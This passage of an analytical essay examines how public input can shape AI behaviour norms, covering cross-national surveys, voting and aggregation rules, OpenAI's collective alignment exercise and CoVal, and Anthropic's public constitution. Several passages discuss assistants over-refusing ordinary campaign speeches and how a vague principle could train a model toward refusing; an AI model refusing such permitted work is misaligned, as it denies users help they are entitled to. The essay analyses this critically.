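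Some participants in the Global Assembly also wanted something more local. A West African member told Curato and colleagues that villages needed forums of their own. A host in South Asia said terms such as "citizens' assembly" came from the global north, and doubted that building new global institutions would mean much to people in poorer countries. After the 2026 assembly, one member, Anna Mbabazi, took the discussion back to her village in Uganda.

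The usual argument for a global assembly is that AI systems cross borders, so decisions about them should too. Patel and Wilson argue that the power to shape AI now lies at the global level, and that national regulation mostly reacts to harm. They are right that a Belgian assembly can't decide how an AI system should behave by default in Kenya, but they don't show that a global assembly could. A global company can ignore an assembly of 100 people from 49 countries at least as easily as one of 60 Belgians, which may have a government's backing.

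It also matters whether the norm has to be the same everywhere. A developer could have its model write one-sided speeches without a caveat in Poland and with one in Kenya, if assemblies in the two countries reached those conclusions. OpenAI's current rules allow little such variation beyond what local law requires, but the company could change them. Where defaults can vary, local assemblies seem better than a global one because they can reflect differences in how countries conduct politics.

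Targeted letters are a harder case because a campaigner in one country can ask an assistant to write letters to voters in another. If an assembly in the campaigner's country would allow the letters and one in the voters' country would forbid them, setting different rules for each country can't satisfy both. The voters have the stronger claim, since the letters are meant to change their election, but they have no vote in the country that allows the letters.

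For norms like this, organisers could hold assemblies in several countries and then send a few members from each to a joint one. Ten countries sending five members each would produce an assembly of 50, about half the size of the Global Assembly, and the members would already have debated the question in their own language. They might feel bound to defend what people at home had decided. Organisers could reduce this risk by asking them to present the reasons given at home by both the winning and losing sides.

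## How far do publics disagree, and how can their answers be combined?

If Kenyans and Poles gave similar answers about the speech for Candidate X, a developer could follow one rule in both countries. If they disagreed, someone would have to choose between their answers or combine them. Disagreement within each country matters too, because a rule that fits the average answer may suit few people there.

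### Forty million decisions about car crashes

The largest study of what people in different countries want machines to do was about self-driving cars. In June 2016 researchers launched the Moral Machine, an online game in which a car can't avoid a crash and the player decides whom it should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues) analyses 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the characters' number, age and sex, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The game combined these factors at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered.

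Players most strongly favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old, so they spared the young in about three of every four choices between the two.

The researchers then grouped 130 countries into three clusters by how similar their preferences were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster.

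The clusters make the world look more divided than the results justify. Before sorting the countries, the researchers rescaled all nine preferences to vary equally between countries. The clusters therefore show which countries resemble each other, but not how far apart they are. Many of the differences were also in the strength of a preference rather than its direction. For example, players in nearly all countries favoured sparing women, but more strongly in some countries than in others. If one country spared the young 65% of the time and another 80%, a majority vote in each would produce the same rule.

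Almost 493,000 players also answered questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. These traits made little difference to their preferences, and none of them reversed a preference. The six traits are therefore poor predictors of who disagrees, but individuals may still disagree often. Players favored the old in about a quarter of the choices between young and old, although other details of the scenarios explain some of those choices.

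The players were self-selected, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies want. They point out that countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers closer to American ones, which is good evidence that the differences between countries are not just noise. But that pattern can't show the views of people who would never play such a game.

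### What people want from a chatbot

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Each participant described in a few sentences how an AI should behave, then had about six conversations with language models, some on controversial subjects. At the start of each conversation, the participant rated answers from up to four of 21 models.

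The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. One model rose seven places when the researchers counted only participants in Africa, and another fell four places among Americans. But these regional results are fragile, since even random samples of 100 participants produced noticeably different rankings. All the participants were also English-speaking online workers, and their countries included only one in Africa and two in South America, according to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*

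The evidence of disagreement within a country is stronger. In the American sample, which the researchers matched to the census on age, sex and ethnicity, even the most popular model would be a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when shown with three others. Some of this disagreement is about style, since longer answers scored higher, but refusals also lowered a model's score. People still disagreed when they had asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists.

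Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale went back to the participants' written instructions and found that truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. No other value reached 25%. But the participants who asked for truthfulness did not all mean the same thing by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, others wanted every side of an argument, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought polite society suppresses. About 11% of participants mentioned limits on what an AI will say. Of these, 65% wanted limits and 23% objected to them, some calling them censorship.

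Another 18% objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users. This is the closest PRISM comes to covering political persuasion, but people who don't want an assistant to push opinions on them may still want its help persuading others. Many participants also attached conditions such as "unless expressly requested", so they were distinguishing defaults from fixed limits. These were brief answers to an open question, so people who didn't mention a value may still care about it.

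### When every option looks the same

A vote can only reveal disagreement if the options differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models give people enough to choose from. YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States, with samples designed to represent each country. Participants chose among four answers to each everyday request. Two answers leaned towards opposite ends of a scale of values, such as traditional or secular, one was balanced, and one was a model's ordinary reply.

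In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the balanced answers but spread widely in every direction. The 21 models the researchers tested were far more alike. Almost all of their English answers had the secular, freedom-minded lean that The Economist also found. The English answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

Some of the spread within countries is probably chance. Each participant saw about seven requests on each of the two main scales, if the requests were split equally between them. People who chose at random among the three prepared answers would also average near the middle of the 0-to-1 scale, but roughly a third of them would score more than 0.15 away from it. The researchers could check this by testing whether people's choices on half the requests predict their choices on the other half.

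The finding about models matters in practice because developers often learn what people want by asking them to pick the best of several model-generated answers. In 60–80% of cases, none of four ordinary answers from a model fell at the traditional end of the scale, or at the end that emphasises security. If all four answers to the request for a speech wrote it with a caveat, nobody could vote for refusal, and the developer might mistake the result for a consensus.

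Asking a model for four answers that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single case. PRISM can't show this as directly, because its participants wrote their own questions.

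### How much of the disagreement lies between countries?

Researchers often measure disagreement by its *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, and calculate what share of the variance lies between countries:

> between-country share = variance of the country averages / total variance

*Differences in work values* (2014) estimates that about 85% of the variation in people's work values is within countries and about 15% is between them. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) also found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, using three sets of surveys that each covered between 19 and 67 countries.

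Even when only a small share of the variation in answers lies between countries, one rule may not suit everyone. Suppose 60% of people in one country want assistants to refuse one-sided speeches, compared with 40% in another country of the same size. If "refuse" counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each country's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.1² = 0.01. Only 4% of the variation lies between the countries, yet their majorities want different rules. If the between-country share were 15%, about 69% of people in one country would want refusal, compared with 31% in the other.

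A newer European study suggests that the share also depends on what researchers ask. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries with those of ten language models and calculated how close each person's answers were to each model's. A person's country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in this closeness, depending on the model. This was about as much as, or more than, 15 personal traits, such as education, income and religion, explained together. Adjusting for these traits barely reduced the differences between countries, so they don't arise simply because some countries have more graduates or more religious people.

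Country and personal traits together explained at most 43% of the variation, so most of it remained even among people from the same country with similar traits. These figures measure how closely people agree with models, which is not quite the same as how much they agree with each other.

For most of the models, country mattered much less when the questions covered only abstract personal values than when they also covered practical and political issues. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to the wider set of questions may reflect a country's political climate and media. If so, Kenyans and Poles could agree that elections should be fair and still disagree about the speech for Candidate X.

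Two recent experiments tested more specific judgements. *CompanionSim* (2026) compared reactions to companion-like behaviour by AI in four countries. People's general ratings of the AI differed considerably between countries, but the effect of the behaviour on those ratings did not differ significantly. A developer who compared only the general ratings might have mistaken the differences for disagreement about companionship. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), the country where a situation took place was the strongest predictor of people's judgements about cultural norms, though their own country also mattered. People may therefore accept that a speech for a Kenyan election should follow Kenyan customs, wherever the person requesting it lives.

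### When majority voting goes round in a circle

When people disagree, organisers need an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many individual answers into one collective answer. Majority voting is the obvious choice and works simply with two options, but it can fail to produce a winner when there are three.

Suppose that people can rank three ways of handling the speech: comply, comply with a caveat, or refuse. They fall into three blocs of equal size:

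- Bloc A: comply, then caveat, then refuse
- Bloc B: caveat, then refuse, then comply
- Bloc C: refuse, then comply, then caveat

Two-thirds prefer complying over adding a caveat, two-thirds prefer adding a caveat over refusing, and two-thirds prefer refusing over complying. Whichever option the developer picks, a majority would prefer another. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

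A cycle gives a great deal of power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If organisers put comply against caveat and then put the winner against refuse, refuse wins. If they start with caveat against refuse, comply wins, and if they start with refuse against comply, caveat wins. A survey of people's favourite options alone would show a three-way tie but not the cycle.

Bloc C causes the cycle. The three options run from most to least permissive, with the caveat in the middle, but people in Bloc C prefer both ends to the middle. Someone could reasonably hold this view if she thought that a caveat protects nobody, because the user will delete it, and only lets the company look responsible. She would want the AI to refuse, but if it didn't, she would rather it did the job without a caveat.

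If everyone instead likes options less the further they are from their favourite, their preferences are *single-peaked*. Bloc C would then rank refuse first, caveat second and comply last. Caveat would beat both comply and refuse, each by two-thirds to one-third.

This works in general because no option can beat the median person's favourite, where the median person is the one in the middle when everyone is ordered by favourite option from most to least permissive. Against any stricter option, the median person and everyone on the permissive side support that favourite, and together they are at least half of the people. Against any more permissive option, it has the support of the median person and everyone on the strict side, who are also at least half. This is why the economist Duncan Black's work on committees in the 1940s made single-peaked preferences so important to the theory of voting.

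Not everyone has to think this way for the cycle to disappear. In the example, it disappears as soon as slightly more than half of Bloc C ranks caveat second. Deliberation might help if it leads people to see the options as points on one scale. But many norms involve more than one scale. An assistant could write the speech without a caveat but refuse to tailor it, or tailor it but label it as machine-written. When people care about different parts of such packages, their combined rankings can form a cycle even if each person's ranking is consistent.

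### Should a small group be able to block a popular rule?

Majority voting also ignores who is on the losing side. Polis, an online consultation tool, offers an alternative. Participants vote on short statements, and software sorts them into *opinion groups* of people who tend to vote alike. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how Polis then scores each statement. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees:

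> estimated agreement = (number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2)

The added numbers *smooth* the estimate, so that if only one person in a group has voted, and voted in favour, the group's estimated agreement is two-thirds rather than 100%. Polis multiplies the estimates for all the groups to get the statement's *group-informed consensus*. One low estimate pulls down the product, so a statement needs reasonable support in every group to score well.

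Suppose thousands of people vote, enough to make the smoothing negligible, and they fall into three groups with 45%, 45% and 10% of participants. The first statement is that the assistant should write the speech without a caveat, and 90% of each large group agree but only 20% of the small one. Overall agreement is 83%, but the score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.16. The second statement is that it should add a caveat, and 70% of every group agree. Overall agreement is 70%, but the score is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.34. Group-informed consensus therefore ranks the second statement higher, even though the first has more support when all votes are pooled.

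The ranking changes again if the software groups people differently. If it merges the small group with one of the large ones, about 77% of the merged group agree with the first statement.

| Statement | Pooled agreement | Score with three groups | Score with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the speech without a caveat | 83% | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Write the speech with a caveat | 70% | 0.34 | 0.49 |

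The first statement now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that scores can vary significantly with the groups, and says on its *Opinion Group* page that there is no one "right way" to find them. Organisers should therefore publish results for several reasonable groupings. If the same statement wins under all of them, the choice of algorithm matters much less.

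The formula also gives a group of 10% the same influence as one of 45%. That is useful if the small group is made up of voters likely to be targeted with persuasive letters, but harder to defend if it is made up of campaign consultants who want to keep their most profitable methods. Letting small groups block change also favours the developer's current norm, which usually stays in place if no alternative scores well.

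Organisers could use countries as the groups, but the smallest country would have as much influence as India, and each country's average would hide the views of its minorities. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should decide democratically how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a deliberative council advised by experts. This is better than leaving the choice to a programmer, but someone still has to decide who sits on the council and how it votes. Organisers can at least choose the rule before they see the answers, so that they can't pick one to get the result they want.

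### One default, national defaults or a common floor

A developer could adopt the same default everywhere, vary it by country, or combine a few common limits with local variation. Suppose two countries of equal size have these favourites, and everyone's preferences are single-peaked:

| | Comply | Caveat | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Country B | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Both together | 35% | 30% | 35% |

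Under one global default, caveat would win. The fewest people rank it first, but it would beat either alternative by 65% to 35%. Only 30% would get their first choice, though nobody would get their last. With national defaults, the assistant would comply in Country A and refuse in Country B. More people would then get their first choice (55%), but at least 15% would get their last.

A single global default is easier to publish, test and explain than a set of national ones. But it may reflect the worldwide average without suiting any country, and a developer could easily mistake its own country's habits for a neutral compromise. National defaults respect differences in law and campaigning, but they treat the country as the most important division when most disagreement may be within countries. Setting them also requires a trustworthy way to find out what people in each country want, which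 is hardest where people can't speak freely.

For norms that mainly affect the user, such as tone, individual settings would probably satisfy more people than either kind of default. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale discuss a similar proposal, *personalisation within bounds*, which lets people adapt a model to their own tastes as long as it follows certain community rules. Individual settings can't settle the norms for political persuasion, though, because the people who hear it have interests too.

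A common minimum standard with local variation suits political persuasion best. The standard could forbid AI systems from writing letters that play on a particular voter's fears, since such letters can cross borders. Each country could then choose whether ordinary speeches carry a caveat. The local rule should normally depend on where the election takes place, not where the user is. A Kenyan in Warsaw who asks for a speech for a Kenyan election would get the Kenyan default.

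It is difficult to decide which norms belong in the floor. The floor may contain almost nothing if every country has to agree to each norm, but it gradually becomes a global default if a worldwide majority can add whatever it likes. Preventing harm to people in other countries and protecting basic rights are both good reasons to include a norm.

### Minorities and the limits of majority rule

National defaults can protect a country from the rest of the world without protecting its own minorities. Wightman and colleagues found that the models agreed less with Muslims than with any other social group in the study. The gap between Muslims and Protestants was more than half as large as the gap between Bulgaria and Sweden, the countries at the two extremes. A default based on average opinion in a mostly Protestant country could easily fail to reflect such a difference.

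Average satisfaction can rise while a minority ends up worse off. Kirk and colleagues simulated what would happen if different groups of Americans chose one model for everyone. When 100 white participants chose, the full sample tended to be more satisfied than when a representative group of 100 did, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the less representative panel.

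Group-informed consensus helps a minority that is large and distinctive enough for the software to identify as a group. A minority of 1% may never form one, and a national sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten of its members. Such a small minority needs protection that doesn't depend on how many people vote for it.

Human rights can provide that protection by ruling out some options before anyone votes. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, protects freedom of expression and the right to vote in genuine elections, and prohibits discrimination on grounds including political opinion, religion and sex. Suppose 80% of a country wanted assistants to write speeches for the governing party but refuse to write them for a party representing an ethnic minority. A developer that takes these rights seriously should reject that norm, however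 representative the survey. The treaty binds states rather than companies, but companies should also respect human rights under the United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights, which are not legally binding.

The public can still decide a lot without violating anyone's rights. When asked for a campaign speech, an assistant could comply, add a caveat or refuse without discriminating, as long as it treated every candidate alike. Refusing everyone would make campaigning harder for some people, but they could still write their own speeches. That justification for refusing will become weaker if AI assistants become the normal way to write.

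Limits on majority rule can also anger the public. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving said that cars must not distinguish between potential victims by personal features such as age, but players of the Moral Machine strongly preferred to spare the young. Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers have to follow public opinion on this, but they warn that governments would need to explain the rule and prepare for a backlash when a car kills a child. A developer that overrides a majority to protect a minority should likewise publish its reasons.

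People who accept the same right can still disagree about what it requires. One person may see a letter that plays on a voter's fears as free expression, while another sees it as an attack on the voter's freedom to choose. Organizers of a consultation can usefully ask where the line between the two should fall, provided they include the people likely to receive such letters.

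## How do public answers become rules for an AI system?

Suppose most participants in a consultation want assistants to write the speech for Candidate X, but not a letter that plays on one voter's fears. Someone has to use their answers to write a norm and train a model to follow it, or to build a test of whether models already behave that way. The result can differ from what people meant because of any of five steps: choosing the cases, translating, inferring a general rule, the company deciding what to accept, and training.

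In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems, according to OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*. OpenAI then formed a team to gather public opinion on how its models behave and implement suggestions, Silicon Republic reported in January 2024. Pilot studies with around 1,000 people led to some changes in the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, although OpenAI acknowledged in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a larger effort to use public answers to revise the rules.

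### The people and the cases

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the others lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. If the others were spread evenly, each of those 18 countries had about 37 participants. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of 16 percentage points, so OpenAI could learn little about how Kenyans and Japanese people differ.

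Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. This requirement excluded most people in several of these countries and meant that everyone judged English text. A refusal that seems polite in English may sound curt in Japanese. The written explanations can also lose meaning when translated into English. If a Chilean calls a speech *engañoso*, a translator could choose "misleading" or "deceptive". A developer might decide that a misleading speech only needs a caveat but that an assistant should refuse to write a deceptive one.

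Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 invented user requests and never read the Model Spec itself. The requests were chosen because people could reasonably disagree about the best reply, and each came with four responses. A model wrote three to represent different opinions about the ideal answer, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the four and explained their ranking. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's ordinary answers are often too alike to reveal disagreement, and this design deals sensibly with that problem.

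The choice of requests still limited what people could say. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the same data, lists the 12 parts of the February 2025 Model Spec on which OpenAI based the requests. They include the rule against targeted political manipulation, but none is specifically about how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a machine or what it should remember about a user. Stanford's participants had clear views on both subjects. People therefore had less chance to point out a subject OpenAI had missed than to disagree with it on those it had already covered.

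### What 80% agreement measures

OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this *Model Spec Ranker* about 80% of the time. Four responses form six pairs, so if OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, a typical participant and the ranker put about five of the six pairs in the same order, compared with three on average for random rankings.

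Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The gaps were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The ranker had already learned from data about human preferences, so the 80% agreement doesn't necessarily show public approval of OpenAI's rules. The ranker may have put the popular response first because it had learned what people like, even where the Model Spec gives no clear answer. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced the ranker. A simple check would be to have the same model rank the responses without the Model Spec. If agreement fell only to 78%, the document would explain very little of the original result.

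In the cleaned data that Hitzig and colleagues published, only about 17 participants judged a typical request, so the margin of error for a single request would be about 24 percentage points. Researchers had to look for patterns across many requests before they could justify changing a rule.

### From cases to a rule

OpenAI tried two ways of finding those patterns. In the automated method, a model looked for disagreements between participants and the ranker, then proposed new wording for the Model Spec. The ranker ranked the same responses again using the new wording, and OpenAI kept proposals that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. One version of this method examined conversations in large batches and another examined them one at a time, and both produced many of the same proposals.

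In the other method, a researcher read the participants' preferences and drafted changes. A model then judged whether people's written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or were unrelated to it. This method was slower than the automated one but caught things it missed. In one conversation, for instance, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

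Both methods face the same difficulty, which is that many different rules can fit the same answers. Suppose participants prefer a response that writes the speech for Candidate X and one that writes an essay against a new tax. Either of these rules would explain their choices:

- Write any political content that a user asks for.
- Write political content for a broad audience, but not for a particular voter.

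Only the first rule allows the letter that plays on a neighbour's fears. To learn which rule people had in mind, researchers would have to show them a case where the two rules give different results, rather than more speeches and essays, and preferably show them the draft rules as well.

OpenAI did not ask participants to approve its final proposals. It acknowledges that its interpretation may not match their intent, and that the only way to be sure would be to ask them about each change and its effects. A second round with even a few hundred of the original participants would have been worthwhile, and it was feasible, since Hitzig and colleagues later brought 685 of them back for another study.

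OpenAI's search for a rule also left out much of the disagreement, because the company was revising a single set of defaults and concentrated on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI suggests that future work could produce several sets of defaults reflecting different values. Until then, if participants split evenly on whether political speeches need a caveat, the existing rule will probably stay.

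### What OpenAI adopted and what it didn't

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally against its safety policies, product changes already under way and practical constraints. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected others on principle or because they were not feasible.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, gives the old and new wording of one adopted change. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text allows political content on any topic for an unspecified or broad audience. Both prohibit exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec contains almost exactly the new wording.

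The change makes the rule clearer, but an assistant could write the speech for Candidate X under either version. OwnYourAI reports that many participants favoured more tailored political content and that a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, lists these two proposals as the ones OpenAI did not adopt.

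| Proposal | Decision in August 2025 | Model Spec of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify that political content for a broad audience is allowed | Adopted | Includes the new wording |
| Allow more tailored political content | Not adopted | Still forbids targeted manipulation |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Still forbids it outside contexts such as art or science |

OpenAI refused to allow more tailored political content because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale. It argues that participants judged single conversations and had no reason to think about what would happen if millions of people made the same request. That objection is fair, but OpenAI designed the questions. It could have told participants that campaigns would have the same tool and asked again, or asked them to imagine receiving the letter. It did neither, so it doesn't know whether people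 would still want tailored persuasion after considering that risk.

It is less clear whether the public influenced OpenAI's policy on erotica. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon produce it for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). The announcement matched what the participants wanted, but they may not have caused it. According to the October Model Spec, which still contained the ban, many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after the first edition came out in May 2024. Measuring the consultation's effect would require knowing what OpenAI planned to do before it asked.

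Two other passages in the October edition fit what participants wanted. Under one, the assistant should respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a risk of suicide, even if the user hasn't stated suicidal intent. The other is an example in which the assistant agrees to write a paragraph against "conversion therapy", practices meant to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity. OpenAI treats such a paragraph as legitimate criticism of pseudoscience, one of the areas where participants and the ranker had disagreed. But OpenAI doesn't credit either passage to the consultation and could have had other reasons to write them.

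OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt public proposals about rules with higher authority. The public therefore has the most influence over guidelines, which users can often change themselves, and the least over root rules, such as the one on targeted persuasion. Stability is a good reason to change root rules slowly. But people who receive political letters can't adjust the sender's settings, so the norms that matter most to them are among the hardest for a consultation to change.

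### Recording why people prefer a response

A ranking shows which response someone liked but not why, so participants in the 2025 exercise also rated *criteria*, statements about what a good response should do or avoid. For each request, they rated six criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. A positive rating meant the assistant should do what the criterion described, and a negative rating meant it should avoid doing so. The further the rating was from zero, the more the participant cared.

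OpenAI released the results in January 2026 as a dataset called CoVal. The full version contains about 15,000 criteria, some of which contradict each other, for 986 requests. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each request.

For example, one invented user asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The table shows how Hitzig and colleagues scored the responses of two OpenAI models against the four core criteria.

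| Criterion | GPT-5 Chat | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage the parent to express unconditional love | 0 | 1 |
| Keep a neutral, non-judgemental tone | 1 | 1 |
| Affirm that same-sex relationships are equally legitimate | 1 | 1 |
| Include conversation starters and a short script | 0 | 1 |

GPT-5 Thinking satisfies all four criteria, while GPT-5 Chat satisfies two. If participants had only ranked the responses, a developer might have thought they preferred the longer one. The criteria suggest more specific reasons, and a reader who disagrees with a criterion can remove it. GPT-5 Thinking still leads three to two without the first criterion, but the models tie if the last is removed as well.

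The same example shows why the core criteria are not a worldwide standard. Majorities in some countries would probably reject the third criterion, and some parents would not see a response that followed it as neutral. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants, about a third of whom lived in the United States.

Another invented user asks about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man having several wives) in rural Senegal. The full version includes one criterion for giving Islamic context and another for leaving out religious commentary unless the user wants it. The core version includes neither, but it does have a criterion for using simple analogies. A Senegalese reader might well care more about the religious context than the analogies.

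Criteria also have to be combined into a score, and the formula can change what they mean. For the full version, Hitzig and colleagues calculate the weight of each criterion as:

> weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

Suppose 16 people give "say that the speech is one-sided" an average rating of 6. Its weight is 6 × 2, or 12. One participant then writes "never add a warning to a speech" and rates it 10. Other participants don't see added criteria, so only that participant rates it, and its weight is 10 × 1, or 10. One person with a strong view would count for almost as much as 16 people with moderate views. This could happen often, because people probably feel strongly about the criteria they take the trouble to write. Hitzig and colleagues say their formula is not necessarily the best and invite others to try alternatives.

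Averages can also hide conflict. If eight people rate a caveat at 8 and eight rate it at −8, the average is zero, the same as if nobody cared. Developers can tell the two cases apart by looking at the individual ratings. They can choose whatever default is convenient if nobody cares about the caveat, but may need to vary it between users or countries if people are divided.

To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, including 297 newcomers from 31 countries, to rank new responses to 140 of the requests. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking for about three-quarters of the pairs. They therefore summarize what this group liked on average reasonably well, but predict what any one person wants poorly.

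### Anthropic's public constitution

OpenAI started with cases and tried to infer rules. *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, had instead asked people to propose general rules and then trained a model on them. The experiment is now old, its model was small, and all its participants were American, but it went further than OpenAI's exercise by testing how public input affected a model's behaviour.

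About 1,000 people, chosen to reflect the American adult population on traits such as age and income, used Polis to submit 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates, combined similar ideas and favoured statements with high group-informed consensus. They then rewrote the resulting statements as principles that a model could use to compare two responses.

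About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what an AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution, using a method called *Constitutional AI*. First, a model writes a response, criticises it using a principle and revises it. The developer then trains the model on the revisions. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the developer uses those choices to train the model further.

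The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age, religion and disability. This is decent evidence that a developer can train a model on the public's principles without making it less capable.

The evidence that the model did what the public wanted is weaker. Participants had emphasised impartiality, yet the two models leaned in similar directions on a test of political opinions. That test measures which Americans a model's answers resemble, so it can't show whether the model handles political requests fairly. A closer test would have been to ask both models for speeches supporting rival candidates and have voters from each side compare them without knowing which model wrote which.

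General principles leave a lot open to interpretation. Suppose someone writes "The AI should not take sides", thinking of a chatbot that volunteers its own views, and a researcher turns this into "Choose the response that takes sides least". If a user asks for a speech supporting Candidate X, refusing takes sides less than writing the speech, so training could push the model towards refusing. The person who wrote the original statement might not have objected to speechwriting.

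A rule can be too broad if it is inferred from cases, or too vague if it is proposed in the abstract. Organisers could combine the two approaches by asking people about cases, drafting a rule from their answers, and then showing the same people the rule and how it would apply to new cases. If people accept the rule but reject its results, it needs revising.

### Did later constitutions use public input?

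According to the Claude 3 model card, released in March 2024, Anthropic's public input work led to a new principle that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. The consultation took place in one country, but it had at least this small effect on a product used around the world.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution. It says Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but doesn't mention a new public vote. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, says the company is still investing in collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback.

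### What a version for several countries would need

Repeating the 2023 exercise in ten countries would take much more than ten times as many participants. If each country produced as many statements and votes as the United States did, there would be about 11,000 statements. If each country used a different language, showing every statement to everyone would take about 100,000 translations. If votes were spread evenly, each statement would receive only three or four from each country, far too few to tell whether Kenyans and Poles disagree about it.

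It would be better for people in each country to discuss and vote in their own language first. Organisers could then take perhaps the 20 leading statements from each country, translate them carefully and put them all to a new sample in every country. They should include some statements that were popular in only one country. Otherwise the shared list would contain mostly bland principles and wouldn't show where a common rule might fail.

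The tests would have to change as well. The 2023 bias test used stereotypes familiar in the United States, and the political test compared models with American survey respondents. Neither would show whether a model treats castes fairly in India or ethnic parties fairly in Kenya. Researchers would need local tests in each language, because a model can follow a principle in English and break it in Swahili.

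Finally, someone would have to decide which constitution to train a model on. A developer could train one model on a joint constitution and compare it with models trained on each national one. If Kenyans liked the joint model almost as much as the Kenyan one, they would lose little by sharing a constitution. If they liked it much less, that would be a good argument for national defaults.

### Whether the model follows the rule

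Training can fail to make a model follow a rule, even one that everybody approved, and OpenAI admits that its models still fall short of the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) examines how to measure efficiently whether models conform to their developers' specifications. Such a measurement should cover each rule separately, because a model could score well on average and still often break the rule on targeted persuasion.

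Suppose people complain that an assistant too often refuses to write ordinary campaign speeches. The rule may be too strict, or it may already allow the speeches while the model fails to follow it. In the second case, loosening the rule may lead the model to write more manipulative letters without fixing the refusals. The developer should therefore test the model against the existing rule before asking the public for a new one.

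### Answers as tests

Public answers can also become tests of models that already exist. The Collective Intelligence Project runs an open platform called Weval for this purpose. A contributor writes a *blueprint*, which lists requests to send to models and what a good response should and should not contain. Weval sends the requests to models from several developers, uses other models to judge the responses and publishes the results. A blueprint based on a consultation about the speech for Candidate X might say:

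- The response should include a speech supporting Candidate X.
- It should tell the user once that the speech gives only one side.
- It should not invent facts about the other candidates.

This approach avoids some of the losses in OpenAI's process. A specific case can be used as it is, so nobody has to guess at a general rule. No company can remove a criterion because it dislikes the answer, and a group in Kenya could publish different criteria from a group in Poland. The results also describe what models do, regardless of what their developers have promised.

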